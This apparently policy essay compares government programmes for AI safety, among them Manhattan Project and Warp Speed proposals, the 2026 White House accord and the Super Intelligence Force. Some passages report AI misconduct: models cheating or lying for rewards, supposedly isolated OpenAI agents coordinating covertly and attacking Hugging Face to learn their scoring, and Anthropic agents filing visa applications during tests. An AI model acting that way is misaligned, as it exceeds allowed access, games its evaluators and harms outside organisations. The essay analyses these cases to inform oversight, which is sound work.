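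The economics blogger Nicholas Decker thinks that fixing alignment failures one by one is good enough. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, he compares alignment with aviation safety. Engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash, but they test, add backup systems and correct faults as they find them, often before anyone has died. Decker also doubts that researchers will learn anything deep about future AI systems until they can study them, which would make a large alignment programme in advance mostly a waste.

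Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replies with a story about a man enslaved by demons. The demons beat him each time he tries to escape, until he stops trying, and conclude that they can safely make a million copies of him and give them superhuman strength. Alexander argues that punishment can teach someone to obey while he is weak without changing what he will do once he is strong. The dispute is therefore about whether AI failures are more like metal fatigue, which does not react to inspection, or like the behaviour of someone who knows he is being watched.

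*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for doubt that does not require an AI system to plot against anyone. Much alignment research consists of judgements that have no clear standard and that people tend to get wrong. For example, researchers must decide whether a result from a weak model applies to a stronger one, and how much more support ten studies provide than one if they all share a method. AI agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but a mistaken finding that an AI system is safe could lead a developer to deploy it before the error is found.

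Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, made a related case in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. According to the summary 80,000 Hours published with the lectures, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalize cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly, so developers can't yet rely on any of the fixes. Christiano called the available fixes "promising but partial" and said developers might need to slow down or stop. Before the lectures, he had said that RLHF itself "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

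In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarized his guest as believing that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Three independent approaches with even odds would still give an 88 per cent chance that at least one worked. But in Patel's summary, the remaining hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves as they improve. Many of the approaches would then depend on people being able to trust safety research done by AI, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt. Christiano's Alignment Research Center works on theory as a backup in case today's methods fail. He told BetaKit that its chance of success was closer to 10 per cent than 50, but it could still be worth pursuing if it rests on different assumptions from today's methods.

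Christiano says his estimates of the danger are personal judgements. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. By November he was telling Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent. According to Infobae, Gizmodo recalled his September figures and noted that urgency helps some AI safety groups raise money, but thought it would be cynical to leave the explanation there. A fundraising motive would not make the argument right or wrong.

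A more substantial reply is that cheating need not grow into a takeover. The blogger Zvi lists several milder outcomes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. For example, an AI system might get its reward and have no further use for control, or people might notice the problem while they could still reverse it. These possibilities make disaster less certain, but they don't make the fixes more reliable. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says he thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

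Fixing known failures is a reasonable endpoint when people can notice and correct a model's mistakes, but a poor one when the first serious mistake could be irreversible. A programme could fund this work as a first stage if it also paid other teams to look for failures that no benchmark covers.

### Testing models and protecting their weights

Better evaluation methods may be the best thing for a government to buy early, because alignment research and any limits on training both depend on them. The government could pay one team to train hidden faults into models and other teams to find them, which would create a test with a known answer. The faults would have to resemble those that arise naturally, which is hard to ensure.

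Having several testers is useful only if developers cannot choose among them, because a company that can pick its own tester will find a lenient one more easily among ten than among two. One public standard with several independent testers would avoid this, much as the shared monitoring board held different vaccine trials to similar rules. The testers would also need access to information that companies keep private. According to Infobae, Christiano complained in his lectures that three researchers from METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, had spent weeks examining Anthropic's data but could not publish the results.

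A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. Developers have a commercial reason to protect their weights, but their losses from a theft could be much smaller than society's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes securing weights as a collective-action problem, because the developer is put at a competitive disadvantage while society gets most of the safety benefit. The government could help pay for security and lend experts to test the defences by attacking them. If they failed to break in, that would be good evidence that the weights were secure, though not proof, since a foreign intelligence service might try harder.

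Christiano told Patel that if developers built a very powerful system and then delayed its release for safety, there was a good chance that someone would steal it or it would leak. The developers would then have a new competitor and less freedom to wait. Restraint therefore depends partly on good security. Many companies can usefully develop locks, secure chips and monitoring software, but each extra site that holds a dangerous model gives thieves another chance to steal it. A programme should have several teams designing defences but store the weights in as few places as possible.

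### Tools for defence

Defensive tools come closest to what OWS bought. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes OWS as "defensive acceleration" and wants the United States to speed up defences against AI risks in a similar way. It argues that companies have too little incentive to do this on their own.

Cybersecurity is the easier case. AI that finds flaws in software can help attackers, but it can also help defenders repair them first, and defenders can distribute a repair quickly. The government could pay several companies to protect the same kinds of system and let independent testers attack the results. Having two good tools would also be better than having one, because they may catch different flaws. But the government would have to control who saw the flaws before the repairs were ready, or even a successful project could help criminals.

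IFP thinks parts of biosecurity favour the attacker, because a dangerous virus could spread faster than people could deploy defences against it. The government could order vaccine platforms that companies can adapt to new diseases, or far-ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air. Trials could measure whether the lamps reduced infections, and a purchase contract could give manufacturers a reason to build capacity early. But IFP also wants companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. Screening is a weakest-link task, because an attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen.

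IFP also argues against buying everything at once. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that software works as intended, would be extremely expensive to apply to all critical infrastructure today, but advances in AI could suddenly make it affordable. IFP recommends first tracking the technology and removing obstacles in government purchasing, so that agencies can act quickly if the price falls.

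### Agreements and restraint

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may hesitate to slow their own AI development if they think others are not doing the same. Verification could ease this problem by letting each side check what the other is training. The programme's product would be a way to detect a forbidden training run without exposing commercial or military secrets. The signatories could pay several teams to develop methods, then have experts stage violations to see which methods caught them.

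Using independent methods would make cheating harder. If two such methods each had a 70 per cent chance of detecting a hidden training run, together they would have a 91 per cent chance. But the rivals would eventually have to agree on a common system, with equipment and inspection rules they all trusted. The system would also have to cover every large data centre, because a country could move forbidden work to one that inspectors missed. A hybrid programme could therefore develop the tools, but it could not negotiate the treaty or secure access to the sites.

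Restraint in training fits the design worst. It has no product to deliver, and paying four developers to stop would achieve little if the fifth carried on. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, others might still deploy dangerous ones. A government also cannot safely learn from failed attempts at restraint, because the failure could be the catastrophe it wants to avoid.

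Research can still make caution less of a disadvantage in the race model by reducing how much speed a competitor loses to reach a given level of safety. A public programme might fund methods that do this and share them with everyone. But to make sure that every developer used them, the government would need authority over companies that had taken none of its money. It had that authority over vaccines in 2020, when Pfizer needed FDA authorization even though it had taken no federal development money.

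## AI proposals and programmes from 2023 to 2026

Some people who call for a Manhattan Project or an Operation Warp Speed for AI want the United States to build very powerful AI before China does, while others want to make AI safe. A government could organize either effort as a hybrid programme, but building powerful AI faster may add to the dangers a safety programme would have to address. The proposals also differ in how centralized they are, from a single national project to private companies under ordinary regulation.

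### A national race to general AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). AGI is usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

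Despite the name, the commission proposed fairly ordinary contracting. It wanted the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, which would do the work under government direction. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the companies' supplies the highest priority rating, much like the one Groves obtained for the bomb. The recommendation did not say who would judge whether the resulting AI was safe enough to use.

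Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a more centralized project a few months earlier. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he expected the leading developers to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort by 2027 or 2028. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might take part through a joint venture or as defence contractors like Boeing, but the government would be in command.

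Aschenbrenner's argument relies heavily on the risk of theft. He argues that no private company can keep its model weights from Chinese intelligence without government help, and that a developer's own safety precautions achieve little once someone else has the model. He also thinks competing companies would rush through the most dangerous period, whereas a single project could use some of its lead to work on safety. He calls his main claim a forecast, though he also describes the project as the only sane option. By early November 2026 the companies had not merged and the federal government was relying mostly on voluntary promises, but his forecast still had time to come true.

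Merging AI developers into one project would remove much of what made the historical programmes hybrid. If avoiding a catastrophe depends on the least careful developer, one project may be safer than five. But if that project chose a bad safety method, no independent rival would be left to try a better one.

Hastings-Woodhouse examines a fully centralized US project without recommending it, and suggests ways to limit this danger. The project would give each line of safety research its own team. Congress would create a board of technical experts that could refuse a new training run, and the people estimating the risks would work separately from those managing them. Technical staff could call an emergency pause. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying an alert system that US intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to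 reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Her most important recommendation is that the project's leaders stay willing to give up the race if they learn they cannot win it safely. That would be hard for a programme Congress had created to race. Separate teams would also share an employer and probably the same models, so they would be less independent than separate institutions.

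### Whether rivals would stand by

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known objection to such a race in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a national project to reach superintelligence would work only if rivals accepted a permanent disadvantage. They think China would be more likely to spy on the project, sabotage it or even attack its data centres, because a country with superintelligence might be able to disarm everyone else. The project would also be hard to hide because it would need enormous amounts of power and equipment in one place.

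The Manhattan Project faced less of this problem, because Germany did not know how far the Americans had got and could not have bombed the project's plants in Tennessee.

One reply is that if a private company such as OpenAI or Google came close to superintelligence, China would have much the same reason to interfere, and the company would be less able to defend itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can accept this, because their argument applies to any bid for dominance, whoever runs it. But the reply still weakens the case for leaving everything to the companies.

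Another reply is to bring in other countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that a US project with allies would frighten rivals less than a purely American one, because a president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack if several allies and companies had to be secretly persuaded to support it. The partners would also need to tell one another when large training runs were due and what the safety tests had found, and they could share some of this information with rivals to reassure them.

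Belfield's argument is stronger for surprise attacks than for the fear of falling behind permanently. An alliance that included nearly all makers of advanced chips might worry China more than the United States alone would.

### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

In May 2023, the economist Samuel Hammond proposed an AI safety programme run as a joint venture under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency (Foundation for American Innovation, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, 2023). The government would compel the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and cooperate on safety research.

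Hammond would sort AI research into three levels of risk:

- Companies could carry on with low-risk work, such as new uses for existing models, as before.
- For medium-risk work, such as slightly more powerful models, they would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the weights private.
- They could do the riskiest training only in government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks.

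Hammond's plans for outside research most closely resemble OSRD. The government would give university scientists access to large models so they could study how the models work internally. It could pay for the research through contracts, competitions or new organizations that each focus on one problem. In 2023 companies had little commercial reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that were easier to understand but performed worse, so public money could have paid for work that nobody else would do.

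But Hammond also wanted the government to build models far more powerful than companies could afford, including some that might be dangerous, to find out early what they could do. He estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had cost at most $200 million to train, and thought several billion dollars would be enough to get well ahead. He accepted that this might produce a superintelligence by accident and preferred to take that risk under controlled conditions.

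This part of the plan is less convincing now than when it was proposed. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that companies and investors were already willing to put tens of billions of dollars into frontier AI, so the government would have needed a much larger budget to stay ahead of them. The controlled conditions have also been less reassuring since July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated attacked an outside company. A data centre with no network connection would be harder to escape from, but people would still have to carry results in and out.

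### Partnerships with companies and allies

Belfield expects that buying the leading AI companies would cost trillions of dollars and that seizing them would lead to long court cases. He therefore proposes a partnership in which companies could make a profit and the US government would make the final decisions. Allied governments and companies would share the costs, have a right to be consulted and be free to leave. He compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, which had one main contractor and several paying allies, though he admits that the programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

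The partnership would start by promising to buy the next generation of AI chips before anyone had made them. It would use the chips to train a pilot model under strict security, with safety tests before, during and after training. If the pilot went well, the partners would build a larger model, and other frontier projects could gradually join. The advance order resembles Pfizer's 2020 vaccine contract, but the government owed Pfizer nothing unless the FDA authorized the vaccine, while the partnership would pay for its chips whether or not the AI that ran on them was safe.

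Belfield ranks three ways of developing advanced AI against one another.

| | Private companies | One national project | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Secure against theft | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safe | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Peaceful | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Hard to misuse | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feasible | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

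These are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate. The last row matters because an allied project that governments could not agree on would have none of the advantages in the rows above it.

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, propose a narrower partnership to work out what hostile governments and criminals could do with the most advanced AI, study how people might lose control of it, and prepare defences. Civilian AI institutes would lead the work, and companies would do most of it. Zelikow and colleagues see no prospect that public institutions will match the companies' money, staff and knowledge. They want long contracts that do not depend on each year's budget, since companies would have to invest heavily before being paid.

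Schmidt co-wrote both this paper and *Superintelligence Strategy*. The two papers' positions are compatible, because a government can pay companies to study threats and build defences without trying to be the first to reach superintelligence.

Both partnerships could help large companies shut out small ones. Zelikow and colleagues think the frontier may be a natural oligopoly, a market with room for only a few firms because costs are so high. A company that also had federal contracts and first claim on scarce chips would be even harder to challenge. Zelikow and colleagues suggest limits on what the partners could own, and perhaps a duty to serve all customers, like the one railways used to have. Belfield, by contrast, would eventually let chip makers sell their best chips mainly, or only, to the partnership. That would make dangerous training easier to supervise, but it could also create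 a government-backed monopoly.

It is uncertain how far the government could force companies to join. Zelikow and colleagues read the Defense Production Act as giving the president enough power to set up the partnership and take the chips it needs. Belfield thinks the act mainly lets the government get its orders filled first. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading might let the government buy so much computing power that private frontier training would have to stop, but that experts dispute whether this would work in practice. The vaccine programme does not settle the question, because it used the act mostly to speed up deliveries of supplies.

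### Warp Speed for capability or for defence

People have used the phrase "Operation Warp Speed for AI" for opposite aims. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye asked the government to speed up the automation of AI research. He wanted a system that could compress ten years of progress into one. The government would define the goal, set the tests, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, and help with security and computing power. The leading companies would keep their own laboratories.

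Laye's proposal is less centralized than a Manhattan Project. He cites a workshop of forecasters and policy experts who doubted that the government could manage AI research directly, because most of the best researchers already worked for a few companies. He was certain that his programme would reach the target within a year, but nobody set it up.

The economic case for OWS does not apply to Laye's programme. Vaccine makers had too little commercial reason to hurry, but AI companies already have strong reasons to automate their own research, and other people would bear much of the harm if the companies moved too fast. A subsidy would encourage the companies to go further with work they already want to do.

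The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants to speed up defences against AI risks, proposes funding work that companies neglect. Its 2025 collection *The Launch Sequence* proposes separate projects for different problems. One would use AI to rewrite old software in a programming language that prevents many common security flaws. Each project could have its own funder, team and test of success, with no single director over them all. Many of the teams need not be frontier developers, so the government would not be relying on the companies whose products create the risk. The weakness of this approach is that nobody involved would control how those companies train their most powerful models.

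The philosopher Nick Bostrom is close to the pluralist end of the scale. His 2025 paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes a model in which private companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to investors worldwide, including foreign governments. He argues that this would rely on existing laws and habits, and that foreigners who owned part of a company would have less reason to fear its success. He defends the model as realistic and as having advantages over a national project or an international laboratory, but does not claim that it is ideal.

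Bostrom's model would give rich investors the most influence, and shareholders might press for speed. The model also includes no programme for safety research. A government could add one, but the model would still depend on regulators strong enough to stop a company when necessary.

| Proposal | Main aim | Who directs | Who pays | Who does the work | Who judges safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China commission | Reach AGI before China | US government | US government | AI, cloud and data centre companies | Not specified |
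| Aschenbrenner | Build and control superintelligence | US government | Mostly Congress | Merged developers | The government's chain of command |
| Hammond | Make AI safe, partly by building stronger models | A civilian agency | US government | Compelled companies, universities | Project officials and outside auditors |
| Belfield | Build frontier AI with allies | US government, after consulting partners | Allied governments, companies, investors | Companies | Evaluators, perhaps with an international agency |
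| Zelikow and colleagues | Study threats and build defences | Civilian institutes | Governments and companies | Mostly companies | Governments |
| Laye | Automate AI research | US government sets the goals | Government and companies | Companies, public laboratories | Government tests |
| Institute for Progress | Build defences | A different body for each project | Mostly governments | Companies, researchers | Depends on the project |
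| Bostrom | Develop AGI in private companies | Companies, within the law | Investors | Companies | Regulators |

### After the Hugging Face attack

By early November 2026, no government had adopted any of the large proposals. Existing measures consisted of company promises, new committees, a science programme and some modest research funds.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of how existing arrangements handle an emergency. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of AI agents when the agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

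OpenAI published its own report. It also paused some of the training of its newest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Outside investigators helped explain what had gone wrong, which is more scrutiny than the wartime Manhattan Project received. But OpenAI itself decided what to pause and when to resume. When a vaccine trial ran into trouble in 2020, the company running it also had to deal with an independent board and the FDA.

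The White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was not publishing its rules and that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Officials may have good reasons to hide the details of some tests, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but a small company cannot prepare for rules it has not seen. In 2020, by contrast, the FDA publicly told every vaccine company what level of protection it expected.

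### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, in which each company promises to do four things:

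- monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and for signs that they are not aligned, and make sure they do not hack other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

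The outside auditors are the most promising part, but they check only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that work as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore look for a lenient auditor.

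Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". That fairly describes how the promises are enforced, since the reports go to a committee of the company's own board. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law. If Congress did so, it could add a common standard and require auditors to report to a regulator.

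The six companies also promised to meet and develop shared safety standards, which raises the antitrust problem that the penicillin makers faced. Courts usually accept technical standards that competitors write together if the benefits outweigh any harm to competition. A joint promise to delay new models would be much riskier, because it would look like an agreement to restrict supply. Good intentions might not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to keep buildings safe.

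Companies have some ways to reduce the legal risk. Under a 1984 law that Congress later extended, companies that register a joint research project can limit their antitrust liability to actual damages, instead of three times that amount. The Justice Department could also review their plans in advance, as it did for the antibody makers in 2020. An agreement to slow down would probably need stronger protection, under the Defense Production Act or a new law.

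Even with official permission, six large companies could act as a cartel by writing standards that they already meet and smaller rivals cannot afford. Publishing the drafts, letting any developer attend and having a government official present would make this harder. Keeping agreements about safety tests separate from any discussion of prices or customers would also help.

### The Super Intelligence Force

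Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the defence under secretary for research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

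The group formally adopted its charter on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that this started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. At the same meeting, the members asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models and accountability for them. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account.

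Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government about hacks, breaches and other incidents. The charter also reportedly includes the question of whether such warnings should be legally required. An early case involved Anthropic, whose agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during tests between May and August. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton says that a company is responsible if its product does this, and that the government told Anthropic to help the affected organizations repair their systems and to keep it from happening again.

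Prompt reports would be valuable because a government that hears about accidents late cannot set sensible research priorities. OSRD's leaders likewise depended on officers who told them what was failing in the field. But the Force resembles OSRD only in its position near the president. Bush had money for contracts and could start a project within days, while the Force's job is to coordinate and recommend. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) notes that the Force will not work as a research laboratory. OSRD was not a laboratory either, so this alone would not stop the Force from running a hybrid programme, but it would need a budget and the power to award contracts.

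Like the Atomic Energy Commission, the Force has two aims that may conflict. Trump wants it to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans from harm. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Ferguson's position has a similar tension. He could help companies understand what safety cooperation is legal, but his agency may also have to act against the companies that the Force wants to succeed.

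Democrats in Congress doubted that a task force could replace enforceable rules. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Supporters can reply that a quick study is a reasonable first step, since Roosevelt also created the National Defense Research Committee without waiting for Congress. That committee, however, could fund research from the start.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it will coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI and act as the department's main contact with the Force. The task force may help the government punish misuse, but it doesn't pay anyone to make AI safer.

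### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the US programme that looks most like the wartime ones, aims mainly to speed up scientific research rather than to improve AI safety. Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy is to connect the supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools of its national laboratories and use them for research in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology. The order requires the department to choose at least 20 important problems to work on.

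Genesis has a central authority, public money and many organizations carrying out the work. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in investments and signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Genesis therefore shows that the US government can still set up a hybrid programme in AI within weeks if the president wants one. It lacks a purchase commitment like those in the vaccine contracts, and progress toward a goal as broad as faster science is harder to judge than the results of a vaccine trial.

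In 2024 Zelikow and colleagues described plans to build up secure computing for testing AI threats at two of the same laboratories, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore. A safety programme could use this equipment to let outside researchers study dangerous models without sending the models' weights to more places.

### Public institutes and money for alignment research

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023. The British one grew out of a taskforce with £100 million, while Congress gave the American one about $10 million for its first full year. Now called the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, they test models and develop ways of evaluating them. Voluntary agreements with developers have often given them access to models before release.

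OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists what government testers can offer that companies lack: classified intelligence, expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence, and secure computing. This is a good argument for public testing, though OpenAI has an interest in the result. The institutes come closest to the FDA's part in the vaccine programme, but unlike the FDA, they cannot keep a product off the market. A tester that needs a company's permission risks losing access if it is too critical.

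The nearest thing to OSRD for AI safety is the Alignment Project, which the UK institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million. It offers researchers grants of up to £1 million, and some can also get computing power and help from the institute's experts. In February 2026 the British government said the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. Governments, charities and companies contribute to the fund.

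The Alignment Project has a central funder, independent performers and a list of problems that the institute considers important. Its grants cover mathematics, economics and computer science as well as experiments on AI models, which should make the projects less likely to fail together. But its £27 million fund is worth only about $36 million, while OSRD's medical branch, which was small by wartime standards, authorized contracts worth roughly $420 million in 2022 dollars. Even if the whole fund went to the first 60 projects, they would get an average of £450,000 each.

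Other public funds are also modest. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and the charity Open Philanthropy started a $20 million programme on safe machine learning.

| | Budget | Authority | Several funded performers | Purchase commitment | Independent judge |
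|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Warp Speed, for comparison | About $18 billion | Two federal departments | Yes | Yes | FDA and trial boards |
| Response to the Hugging Face attack | No public programme | Mostly OpenAI | No | No | Outside investigators, after the event |
| White House accord | None | The companies themselves | No | No | Outside auditors, with no common standard |
| Super Intelligence Force | No research fund announced | Advises the president | No | No | No |
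| Genesis Mission | More than $320 million announced in December 2025 | Department of Energy | Yes | No | Mainly the department |
| US and UK institutes | About $10 million and £100 million at the start | Mostly voluntary agreements | Some | No | The institutes test models themselves |
| Alignment Project | £27 million by February 2026 | Chooses grants, no power over developers | Yes | No | Experts review proposals, but there is no agreed endpoint |

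A larger alignment programme would have to decide how to deal with the frontier developers. During the Second World War the US government paid DuPont to make plutonium, but DuPont had not created the threat from Germany. If a government pays AI companies to make their products safe, it may reward them for creating the danger. The companies could also use the public money for safety work they would have done anyway and spend what they saved on building more powerful models.

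The Alignment Project has a different version of this problem, because companies help pay for it. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have also supported it. It seems fair for companies to help pay to reduce the risks they create. But researchers may be slower to publish bad news about a sponsor, and a sponsor can stop funding the project.

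Excluding the developers completely would also be a mistake, since they have the most capable models and many of the people who understand them. Companies "should not grade their own homework", as Zelikow and colleagues put it, but they can still do some of the safety work. A public funder could pay them only for work beyond what they already do, require them to give outside researchers access, and leave the choice of projects and the final tests to people the companies do not pay. Governments could also replace company donations with a compulsory levy, so that no company could withdraw funding because it disliked the results.
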